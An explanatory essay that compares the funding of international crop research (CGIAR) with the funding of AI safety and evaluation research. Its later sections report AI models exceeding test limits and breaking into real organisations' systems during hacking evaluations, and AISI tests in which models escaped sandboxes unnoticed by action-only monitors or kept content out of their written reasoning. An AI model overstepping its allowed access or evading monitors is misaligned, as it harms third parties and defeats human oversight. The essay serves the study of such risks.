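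Donors have reasons to want control, however. They must justify the spending at home, and in December 2025 members of CGIAR's donor council asked for short results to show their ministers "without caveats", according to CGIAR. Some donors had held money back until the network improved its audit and ethics checks. Earmarking can also correct a centre's neglect, for example if a donor paid for breeding yams, which public scientists have largely passed over.

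### More goals, less money

CGIAR added seven centres in the 1970s to the original four, mainly for crops and livestock. In the 1980s and 1990s it added six more, for areas including forests, fish and the environment. According to Alston and colleagues, its funding in 2016 prices peaked at over $1 billion in 2014, after a surge in response to high food prices, and fell to about $800 million by 2018. The 2024 budget of about $1 billion was worth somewhat less than $800 million in 2016 prices.

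CGIAR has taken on more goals over time. It now aims to improve nutrition, incomes, gender equality, the climate and biodiversity, and counts each as a separate goal. CGIAR's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes how the network tried to simplify by merging 33 research initiatives and five platforms into 13 programmes and moving to a six-year planning cycle. In the 2026 pooled budget, those programmes get less than $14 million each on average.

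Fowler and Coffey call this "mission creep". Their criticism is somewhat more credible because both have supported the centres for decades and want them to have more money. Goals are easy to add while budgets grow, since no existing programme has to shrink, but they are harder to drop once they have staff and donors who will defend them.

There is less evidence that breeding is worth more than the newer work. The finding that CGIAR's soil and water research has lower returns rests on only five estimates. Some of the new goals also address fair complaints about the Green Revolution, such as its neglect of dry land and damage to the environment.

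Fowler and Coffey want the centres to concentrate on "sustainable productivity growth" and to make measurable productivity gains a condition of all their work. Their definition of the term includes nutrition and the environment, but if applied strictly, the condition could still exclude high-zinc wheat, which does not raise the harvest. A narrower purpose would help only if it still covered the work that nobody else will pay for.

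### When one donor leaves

In 2017 five donors provided 45% of CGIAR's money, and ten provided 60%. Low- and middle-income countries, whose farmers its research centres serve, gave 8.5%. Middle-income countries could probably afford more, since as a group they now spend more on public farm research than rich countries do.

Single centres can depend even more on one country. CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, received $135.1 million in grants in 2023, $80.7 million of it from the United States, according to Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*. The Gates Foundation gave $40.9 million and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) $34.7 million.

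Early in 2025 the Trump administration paused all American foreign aid for review, and by March it had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. USAID had funded farm research at international centres and at a group of American university laboratories called Feed the Future Innovation Labs (Food Tank, *After USAID, Who Will Fill the Gap in Agricultural Research*, 2026).

Kansas State University ran two of these labs. The Kansas State Collegian's *K-State lab loses $50 million after executive order* (2025) reports that one lost its whole grant and that the other, which worked on cereals, had been ordered to stop work. The $50 million was the most the first lab could have received over five years, or about $10 million a year. Its director, Vara Prasad, told Sentient, a news site, that the staff had expected a review and "were willing to respond to the new agenda". The lab lost its grant even though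 it was ready to change direction to keep its donor.

Some CGIAR centres lost up to 40% of their funding, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC22* (2025). On 3 June 2025 the United States gave up its seat on the donor council. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, which includes the old Colombian centre, spent $188 million that year against revenue of $177 million. It had enough reserves left to cover 86 days of spending, according to Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT's *Finances*.

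Other donors were also cutting aid. SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships* cites planned cuts of 37% in France in 2025 and 26% in Germany between 2023 and 2026. The American withdrawal therefore probably explains only part of the fall in CGIAR's pooled budget, from $344 million in the 2025 plan to $221 million in the 2026 plan. CGIAR assumes new pooled contributions will be no higher in 2027.

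| Pooled budget, $ million | 2025, as approved | 2025, revised in June | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | 51.8 | 36.0 | 21.6 |
| Gene banks | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Sustainable farming | 36.0 | 25.1 | 15.2 |
| Climate action | 18.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Gender equality | 12.0 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Digital tools | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| All 13 programmes | 288.7 | 219.6 | 177.0 |

CGIAR set aside money for the gene banks first, which makes sense because nobody can replace a lost seed collection. It then gave minimum amounts to three support programmes, including digital tools, and divided the remaining untied money according to each programme's projected benefits in 2040.

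Breeding lost 58% of its planned budget, while the programmes as a whole lost 39%. Most of the measured gains from CGIAR came from breeding, so the deeper cut is surprising for a network under pressure to concentrate on its strengths. But donors' earmarks also shaped these totals, and grants from outside the pool pay for breeding too, so the table does not show how much breeding the centres will do in total.

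A sudden funding cut is particularly damaging to breeding because the work is slow. If a ten-year programme has a 5% chance each year of losing its only donor, it has about a 60% chance of reaching the end. Restarting it later may mean training new breeders and repeating several generations of crosses.

CGIAR's leaders have responded partly by changing how they argue for money. The 2025 summary recommends more emphasis on the links between food security and national security. A CGIAR paper for American readers stresses exports, protection from crop pests and alternatives to migration. Such arguments need not change the research, but they recall the Cold War motives behind the first programmes and make it harder to defend work on a crop that matters only to poor farmers far from any donor.

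By June 2026 the United States again had a voting representative at the council, according to CGIAR's *SC24 Chair's Summary* (2026), which does not indicate how much American money will return. China may also become a larger partner. CIMMYT had more visits from Chinese scientists after its budget troubles began, the Pulitzer Center reports, and China now spends twice as much on farm research as the United States. A new large donor would help the budget but bring its own priorities.

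### From One CGIAR to a board of centres

Donors have also tried to keep the network to its purpose by reorganising it. Each centre is a separate organisation with its own board, and the centres compete for the same donors. In 2020 the donors backed a reform called One CGIAR, under which the same eight to ten people would sit on every centre's board and hold two-thirds of the votes (CGIAR, 2020). A single executive team would take charge of the network by 1 August (CGIAR, *SC10 Chair's Summary*, 2020).

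CGIAR later replaced this arrangement with a partnership board, but in 2025 the chair of the donor council still complained that the central bodies and the centres overlapped. The network had more than a hundred separate agreements with host countries.

In June 2026 the donors unanimously approved another design. The chairs of 12 centres' boards hold two-thirds of the 18 seats on the new CGIAR Board, and independent members hold the other six. Under the 2020 plan, the central group held two-thirds of the votes at each centre. Hailemariam Dessalegn, a former prime minister of Ethiopia, became the new board's first chair in August, CGIAR announced.

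The new design may win more cooperation from the centres, whose scientists know the work best. But the chairs must also decide on cuts that could affect their own centres, and the donors have asked the Board to manage conflicts of interest carefully. FSLC would go further and reduce the central organisation to a small team spread across the centres. Central functions, including independent evaluation, will take $44 million in 2026, which is 20% of the pooled budget but about 6% of all the new money CGIAR expects.

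Neither design deals with the main obstacle, which is that a board can set priorities only for money it controls. The donors who asked for one CGIAR still send most of their money to separate centres and projects. According to CGIAR, a working group has proposed changing fees and donors' voting rules to encourage pooled giving. These changes would probably do more to steer the network than another new board would.

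### Old seed and unsuitable seed

A company that sells a poor variety loses customers, but a public breeder may release one, count it as an achievement and hear little from the farmers who ignored it. CGIAR reported 788 new varieties for 2022–24, but releasing a variety is only the first step toward getting farmers to grow it.

Many farmers who adopted modern varieties years ago still grow those same varieties. If breeders raise potential yields by 1% a year, farmers who switch every five years grow varieties that are on average two and a half years old, with potential yields about 2.5% behind the newest. Those who switch every 20 years are on average about 10% behind, even before any loss of disease resistance.

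*Quality Seeds, Improved Varieties* lists many reasons why farmers are slow to replace old varieties. They may not hear about new ones, may lack cash at planting time or may fear a bad first harvest. Governments mostly respond with seed subsidies, which lower the price but leave the other problems in place. Public funders have also spent much less on producing and distributing seed than on breeding it.

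Most of these explanations assume that the new seed is good and the farmer is hard to reach. In *New seeds, better seeds?*, Puerto tested whether the seed itself might be wrong for the farmer. After seven years of breeding drought-tolerant beans, Costa Rica's national programme had several candidates. It would normally release only one for the whole country.

Puerto ran an experiment with 800 small farmers. Half of them first grew the candidate varieties in their own fields and ranked them. Their preferences varied widely, and no variety was the favourite of most farmers. Puerto then offered some farmers the variety they had preferred and others the one scientists had chosen for everybody.

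Farmers were 18 percentage points, or 41%, less likely to buy the scientists' choice. The gap was wider on farms far from the breeders' laboratory, as one would expect if breeders select for the conditions around them. Farmers who planted their own preferred variety harvested 31% more than with ordinary beans, without using more fertiliser, labour or seed, while those who planted the scientists' choice harvested no more than with ordinary beans.

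Many farmers did not buy new seed even when they had a free choice. Almost all those in the field trials had said they would adopt a new variety, but only 43% bought one when Puerto offered it, and only 56% thought the new seed was strictly better than their own.

The purchase figures are strong evidence because Puerto randomly assigned what to offer each farmer. The yield figures are weaker because they compare only the plots of farmers who chose to buy, although Puerto adjusted for differences in plot quality. The season also had little drought, so the yields barely tested the main advantage of the scientists' choice. A breeder planning for the next twenty years may reasonably value drought tolerance more than a farmer planning for the next harvest does.

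Puerto argues that such mismatches persist because public breeders face little competition. Where most farmers save seed or trade it informally, breeders do not lose customers to rivals. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the seed that farmers could buy, not the number of breeders, so it did not test this explanation.

More competition would not help every farmer. India's competing seed companies did little for millet growers in the driest zone. Customers steer research towards people who can pay, so public breeders need another way to learn what other farmers need, such as trials on farmers' own fields before a release. Costa Rica could also release three or four bean varieties instead of one, though it would then have to multiply and distribute seed of each.

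### What steady money bought

Public research systems have done well when donors were patient, and this is the best argument in their defence. Iowa State's breeders worked on their maize population for about forty years before they released B73. Few donors would promise to fund a project for that long, and a company would have struggled to justify it.

CGIAR's gene banks hold about 700,000 samples of seed and other plant material, most of which will never become a variety. They are valuable because they can provide a resistant plant when a new disease appears. CIMMYT's collection supplied India with resistant wheat during the outbreak of a rust called Ug99, according to Agro & Food Processing.

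Evidence from many sciences favours long, flexible funding less clearly than Fowler and Coffey suggest. Professors in Myers and Tham's study said that longer grants would hardly change their research strategies. But American professors usually keep their jobs when a grant ends, whereas a centre's breeders may lose theirs. For a centre, steady funding matters mainly because it keeps skilled people working with their plants.

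An endowment is one way to provide steady funding. The Crop Trust, an international organisation that supports gene banks, invests donors' money and spends the returns, so one bad year for aid budgets does not threaten the seed. It spent $21 million in 2025, according to its *Finance and Investment*. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, it would need about $660 million to cover the gene banks' share of CGIAR's 2026 budget, and about $1.3 billion to cover the breeding budget that CGIAR had planned for 2025. A large endowment would also make it harder for donors to change a breeding programme when they had good reasons to.

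Companies' research is unstable too, because it rises and falls with sales, and a merger can suddenly end a programme or hand it to a new owner. Bayer spends nearly $2.5 billion a year on farm research, mostly on what it can sell, and relies on CIMMYT to spot new crop diseases early, one of its executives told the Pulitzer Center.

CGIAR's funding depends on politics in countries where few of the farmers it serves live, whereas a company's research at least follows what its customers buy. CGIAR's funding peaked in 2014, the same year as the large seed companies' research spending, and then fell with it, because high food prices had encouraged both. Public money could make up for falls in private research if it held steady when crop prices dropped.

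## Who pays for AI safety and evaluation research, and what is left out?

Seed companies neglect cassava and millet because the growers cannot pay. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have customers with plenty of money. But those customers can hardly judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it could harm never buy one. Some safety research is still profitable because it improves the product. Charities and a few governments fund part of the rest, and charitable spending has grown quickly since 2024.

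### From training to testing

Much AI safety research happens while developers are training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people preferred. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots more useful, so companies had good reason to pay for it.

Other research deals with models in use. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers. A company can have a second model read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans, and block anything dangerous. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that a system is monitorable to the degree that people can tell from such evidence what it is doing.

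Evaluation means testing a system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. In August 2026, AISI reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The model had real internet access and lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

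The test revealed behaviour that matters to anyone who uses the model, but it also caused some of the harm it was meant to help prevent. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, had begun to monitor tests as they ran, and could resume most of its work.

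### The topics companies publish on

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic.

| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
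| Interpretability | Work out from a model's internal numbers what it believes and how it reasons | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model's behaviour reliable when it meets unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce a model's tendency to gain power | 3 |
| Honesty | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
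| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create a deceptive model on purpose, to see whether safety methods work on it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems dealing with one another | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it has bad aims | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons why a company might work on a topic: a better reputation, compliance with regulations and a more useful product. All three apply strongly to human feedback, since a model that follows instructions sells better and is less likely to insult a customer. Robustness also helps sell models, because a business will not let an AI system handle its orders if an odd message can make it fail. Interpretability benefits companies less directly, but it could help them comply with laws that require them to explain automated decisions.

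Model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design had three papers in total, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on them. A company could capture little of the value of the results in any of these areas. Nobody will buy a model organism that researchers have trained to deceive. An accident between two companies' agents is only partly each company's problem. Systems with proofs of safety might take many years to build, and customers may not pay extra for a proof they cannot understand.

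A count of papers is only a rough measure of research effort. It leaves out unpublished work, which may be considerable because publishing a safety method can help competitors and describing a safeguard can help people get around it. It also gives a short paper the same weight as one that took a large team a year. Delaney and colleagues added their analysis of incentives partly to make up for these limitations.

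The list is also dated. The developers had published nothing on control by mid-2024, but by 2026 they were using agents in their own research and needed ways to control them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes at length how the company monitors its internal agents, isolates them and blocks dangerous actions. This fits the analysis by Delaney and colleagues, who had left control off their list of topics likely to stay neglected. Anthropic also relies partly on experience with training processes that its staff designed to produce bad behaviour, which is close to research on model organisms and fits their forecast less well.

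Charitable funding helped to start some of this work. Redwood Research, a non-profit, pioneered research on AI control and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, according to its funder Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation. Companies might have reached the same ideas once they needed them, though probably later, so Redwood's work is only suggestive evidence that outside money can start research that companies then take up.

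### Damage a company does not pay for

Research on some of the most dangerous failures is among the least commercially valuable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives several reasons why AI companies will spend too little on preventing a catastrophe.

The simplest reason a company might spend too little on safety research is that it can lose only what it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $50 billion, its model has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion research project would halve that chance. The project would save society $5 billion on average, which is half of 1% of $1 trillion. But the company could never pay more than its $50 billion, so the project would save it only half of 1% of that, or $250 million. The company would sensibly turn the project down, although society would get back five times the cost.

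Competition makes the shortfall worse. Safety research has large upfront costs, and if a company publishes the result, its rivals can use it for free. Trout also thinks companies see the race for market share as a matter of survival, which favours research that brings in customers soon. A disaster would hurt the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt nuclear power's in the United States, but each company counts only its own share of that loss. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

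Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, and so has an interest in showing that the market falls short. But Trout's reasons are ordinary economics, and Trout does not claim that companies neglect all safety. Companies lose business when customers notice that a product keeps making mistakes. The shortfall should be largest for rare disasters that mostly hurt people who are not customers.

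Comparing competitors' models also earns a developer little. It cannot usually examine a rival's model before release, and few people would believe its verdict if it could. A public body can get that access and be believed. AISI, for example, has priority access to leading models and has measured how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best private ones at hacking. The downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as private models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments need this measurement to judge how long they have to prepare before a new ability spreads.

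Companies also have a reason to keep bad results quiet, because a developer that publishes them looks worse than a rival that never looked for problems. Some companies still publish them. Anthropic, for example, has released accounts of its own models breaking into outside companies' systems.

### What developers, charities and governments spend

Developers' own spending is the hardest part to measure. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in safety research, but does not say how much. Even published budgets would be hard to compare across companies, because there is no clear boundary between making a model safer and making it better. A company that counted human feedback as safety work could report a very large figure without funding any research on deceptive models.

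OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by AISI for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund totals £27 million from several partners, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That would average at most £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects.

The best-documented large sums come from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the training of new specialists in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

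Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose in 2018 that people could check AI systems by having them argue against each other. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution wants mathematical theory and careful experiments to keep closer pace with AI developers, and plans for AI systems to do part of the research. It hopes either to gain much more confidence in its safety methods or to find out why that is so hard.

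Resolution will pay well above what non-profits and universities usually offer but will not match the company shares that developers give their staff. It has only one funder for now, as one of the American university laboratories had before the government cancelled its farm research grant in 2025. Resolution hopes to find more funders once it has shown some results.

Coefficient Giving made its decision on Resolution within six weeks of the first conversation. It took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Deciding this quickly suits a subject that changes every few months, but it leaves less time to find weaknesses in a proposal. The organisation says its main limit is now staff time, which suggests that more money alone would not produce much more research straight away.

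Charitable funding may also depend on the success of the companies whose products it helps to check. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. Resolution likewise expects new money from the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's listing. Even well-intentioned donors would lose wealth if investors lost faith in AI, and they might then cut their grants, possibly just after an accident had shown why the research was needed.

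Among governments, Britain has made the clearest recent commitment to evaluation. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million (about $161 million) for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*. Britain founded the institute in 2023 to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, in the words of the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It now has more than 100 technical staff.

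The same announcement included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits will probably cost the companies much less than that to provide, and the laboratory will use their products for its work. The laboratory will be separate from AISI, but the government that tests these companies' models will also receive a large gift from them.

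The United States government has put far more money into using AI than into checking it. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Chris Fall, who led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for testing AI models, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job and gave no public reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

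American agencies could also influence AI through the conditions on their ordinary grants, but they have rarely tried. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) searched 40,514 grant notices that non-defence agencies published between 2009 and 2024. It found 407 that offered money for AI work or encouraged applicants to use AI, and only nine programmes with criteria or conditions specific to AI. When the housing department paid for security cameras in public housing, no rule in the grant forbade using them with facial recognition to track tenants, and local officials did so. The department banned automated surveillance in later grants.

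Other public programmes began with smaller sums. Canada's 2024 federal budget provided for a national AI safety institute. That year Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. This is safety by design, and the three developers had published two papers on it. The US National Science Foundation invited proposals for research on safe learning systems in 2023, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 the European Commission advertised a contract for help with testing models under the European Union's AI Act.

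| Who pays | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Grants promised during the year, some of which will last several years. It includes work on AI security and on training specialists |
| Britain, October 2026 | £120 million | An addition to AISI's existing budget |
| Britain, 2024 | £59 million | Safeguarded AI, over several years |
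| Canada, 2024 | C$50 million | Five years of the national institute |
| US National Science Foundation, 2023 | $20 million | One call for proposals, including charitable money |
| US Congress, 2024 | Up to $10 million | One year of the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| European Commission, 2025 | About €9 million | One contract for testing |

These figures shouldn't be added together, because some are promises for several years and others are budgets for one, and the American call includes charitable money that would be counted as public. Coefficient Giving, an American charity, expects to commit more in a single year than any of these public programmes has received in one announcement. A government that wanted to influence the direction of safety research would have to take into account Coefficient Giving's choices as well as the developers'.

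### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers three dangers: misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend; AI systems that automate AI research; and AI help with chemical and biological weapons.

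METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was most likely low as of July 2026, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

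Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If safeguards kept the risk low, a more capable model with the same safeguards might also be safe, but if the models were not capable enough to do great harm, the reassurance weakens as they improve. Anthropic's customers could not easily have worked out which was true, because some of the evidence was in examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

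METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. METR made only small changes after Anthropic's comments, and none altered the conclusions. The review is therefore a good check on Anthropic's reasoning but a weaker one on its facts, because the reviewers had to rely on the company's own account for most of the data.

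METR had much better access for its next review. Its staff used extensive non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose whether the removals affected any important finding. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

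Preparing data for an outsider can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems three times during hacking tests. A faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of everything a model did in a test, but its search had left some out. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff came across the missing ones and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic published an account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

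METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assesses the danger from AI agents inside four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies could have assessed the others this way. But they all took part by choice, and a company with something to hide could have declined.

### AISI's report on monitoring

Monitoring works best when a model writes out its reasoning, because a monitor can then read its plans as well as its actions. In May 2026 AISI warned that this advantage might fade, and on 2 December it announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of new models showed this happening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties useful for monitoring are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

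The researchers ran several kinds of test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

- They gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems worth about six minutes.
- They told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
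- They told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers had asked it to escape and had tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results do not show how often a model would try to escape in ordinary use, and AISI did not claim that they did. But a monitor that reads only actions is clearly a weaker defence than it was a year earlier, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

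A single developer would struggle to produce this sort of result. AISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and another under the code name DERWENT, whose maker it did not disclose. Comparing companies reveals a trend in the industry, whereas one company's results might reflect only its own training choices. The finding is also unwelcome to every developer, since all of them rely on monitoring to some degree, but AISI had no sales to lose by publishing it.

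Keeping DERWENT's identity secret is a weakness, however, because its rate of unnoticed escapes was 32% and its customers may want to know which product it is. AISI depends on companies to show it unreleased models, and it probably has to accept some confidentiality in return.

### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers can reasonably respond that they have the models, the computing power and many of the best researchers, and that they see failures long before anyone else. Reducing the risks of AI was also among the main motives of the founders of the three companies in Delaney and colleagues' study. OpenAI describes safety research as critical to its mission.

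Anthropic's search for break-ins is a good example of work only a developer can do, because no outside group has the records and few could pay for the computing. After finding the one it had missed, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company found the four known cases and no others as serious. Reading all 481 million transcripts at one a minute would have taken about 4,000 people working full time for a year.

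Developers can also retrain a model when they find a flaw in it, whereas an outside researcher can publish the finding. Public money spent on human feedback or robustness might therefore duplicate work that companies already do well and would have paid for anyway.

Some critics of AI companies also depend on them. METR and AISI can test an unreleased model only if its maker cooperates. Outside evaluators make mistakes too, as AISI did when its test reached real people. A company with more staff and better security might have prevented that, although Anthropic's four break-ins also happened during evaluations, and one outside partner had built all of those evaluations.

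These are good reasons for developers to do most of the safety research on their own models, but weaker reasons to let them alone judge the results. Anthropic had the data, the staff and the motive, but it still missed a break-in until METR's request led it to look again. Anthropic and METR reached the same verdict on misalignment risk, but METR trusted the safeguards less, and a company is badly placed to doubt safeguards it built. OpenAI itself writes that no single organisation can ensure that very powerful AI is safe.

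Disclosure shows the gap in the developers' case most clearly. A company can decide which tests to run, which results to publish and whether to let a reviewer in, and it can reverse any of these decisions when competition gets harder. If Anthropic stopped inviting METR to review its reports, the public would still get a risk report, but nobody outside the company would have seen the examples left out of it.

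## Which lessons from crop research hold for AI safety?

Writers on AI policy have drawn on the history of farm research mainly to argue for spreading AI, not for making it safer. Frazier (2025), in *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?*, wants American public universities to send staff to teach small businesses about AI, as a 1914 law had them do for farmers. The staff would also warn businesses about biased hiring tools and scams. A proposal in Fortune (2025) would connect research universities with community colleges in a system named after the land-grant colleges, which Congress founded in the nineteenth century to teach farming and engineering. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Green Revolution* calls the Green Revolution the closest historical parallel to the spread of AI, because people who already had advantages gained most from it.

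Scholars who design international bodies for AI have taken their models from fields other than crop research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, health partnerships, financial standards and arms control among them. No published work seems to compare CGIAR with AI safety research, so the comparison below is new and other researchers have not yet had a chance to criticize it.

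### Choosing what to fund

Companies in both crop breeding and AI neglect work they cannot sell. A funder can therefore ask how much a company could earn from the result of an AI project, just as it can for a crop.

In AI, the research that companies neglect can change quickly. Seed companies have neglected India's driest millet land for decades, but the leading AI developers were publishing nothing on AI control in mid-2024 and needed it for their own agents by 2026. A donor who committed in 2024 to fund five years of control research might have spent much of that time duplicating the developers' work.

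It is also harder to tell whether money for AI safety has funded safety work. A grant for millet funds work on millet, but an AI developer can describe work that makes its models more capable as safety work. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns of this "safety-washing". A funder needs specialists to tell safety work from capability work.

Many of those specialists work for the developers. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies*, much AI knowledge is private, whereas governments funded more of the research behind many earlier technologies. India's small seed companies learned to breed hybrids partly from former ICRISAT and university scientists, but a public AI laboratory often has to hire from companies that pay more.

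### Testing somebody else's model

CGIAR's centres owned their breeding material. Jefferson writes in *When Public Goods Go Private* that when the network began, the centres thought private ownership of their results was contrary to its mission and gave varieties away. No company could stop IRRI, one of the centres, from crossing two kinds of rice, but an evaluator who wants to test an AI model before release has to ask the company that made it for access.

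The company decides how long the test lasts and which version the evaluator sees. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators used up to three versions: the model with its normal filters, the model without them, and a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing the helpful-only version shows what it could do for someone who had got past its protections.

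Three weeks can be too short to find a rare fault. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, and a team can run and check 50 tasks a day. In three weeks, or 15 working days, the team checks 750 tasks and has a 47% chance of missing the fault. In 60 working days it checks 3,000, and the chance falls to 5%. A larger team could work faster, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often lack information and model access as well as time.

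Companies can also refuse to let public institutes test their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep further models from the institute.

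An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to be tactful, which CGIAR's breeders did not have when they reported that a variety had failed. About five weeks before the first refusal became public, AISI had described how Mythos 5 affected real people during a hacking test. This timing does not show that the report caused the refusal, and cooperation continued. In October Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident alongside an independent report from AISI, and by December AISI had results from a pre-release version of a later model, Mythos 5.2.

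The public may not learn of a refusal. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The September refusal became known because people familiar with it spoke to a newspaper.

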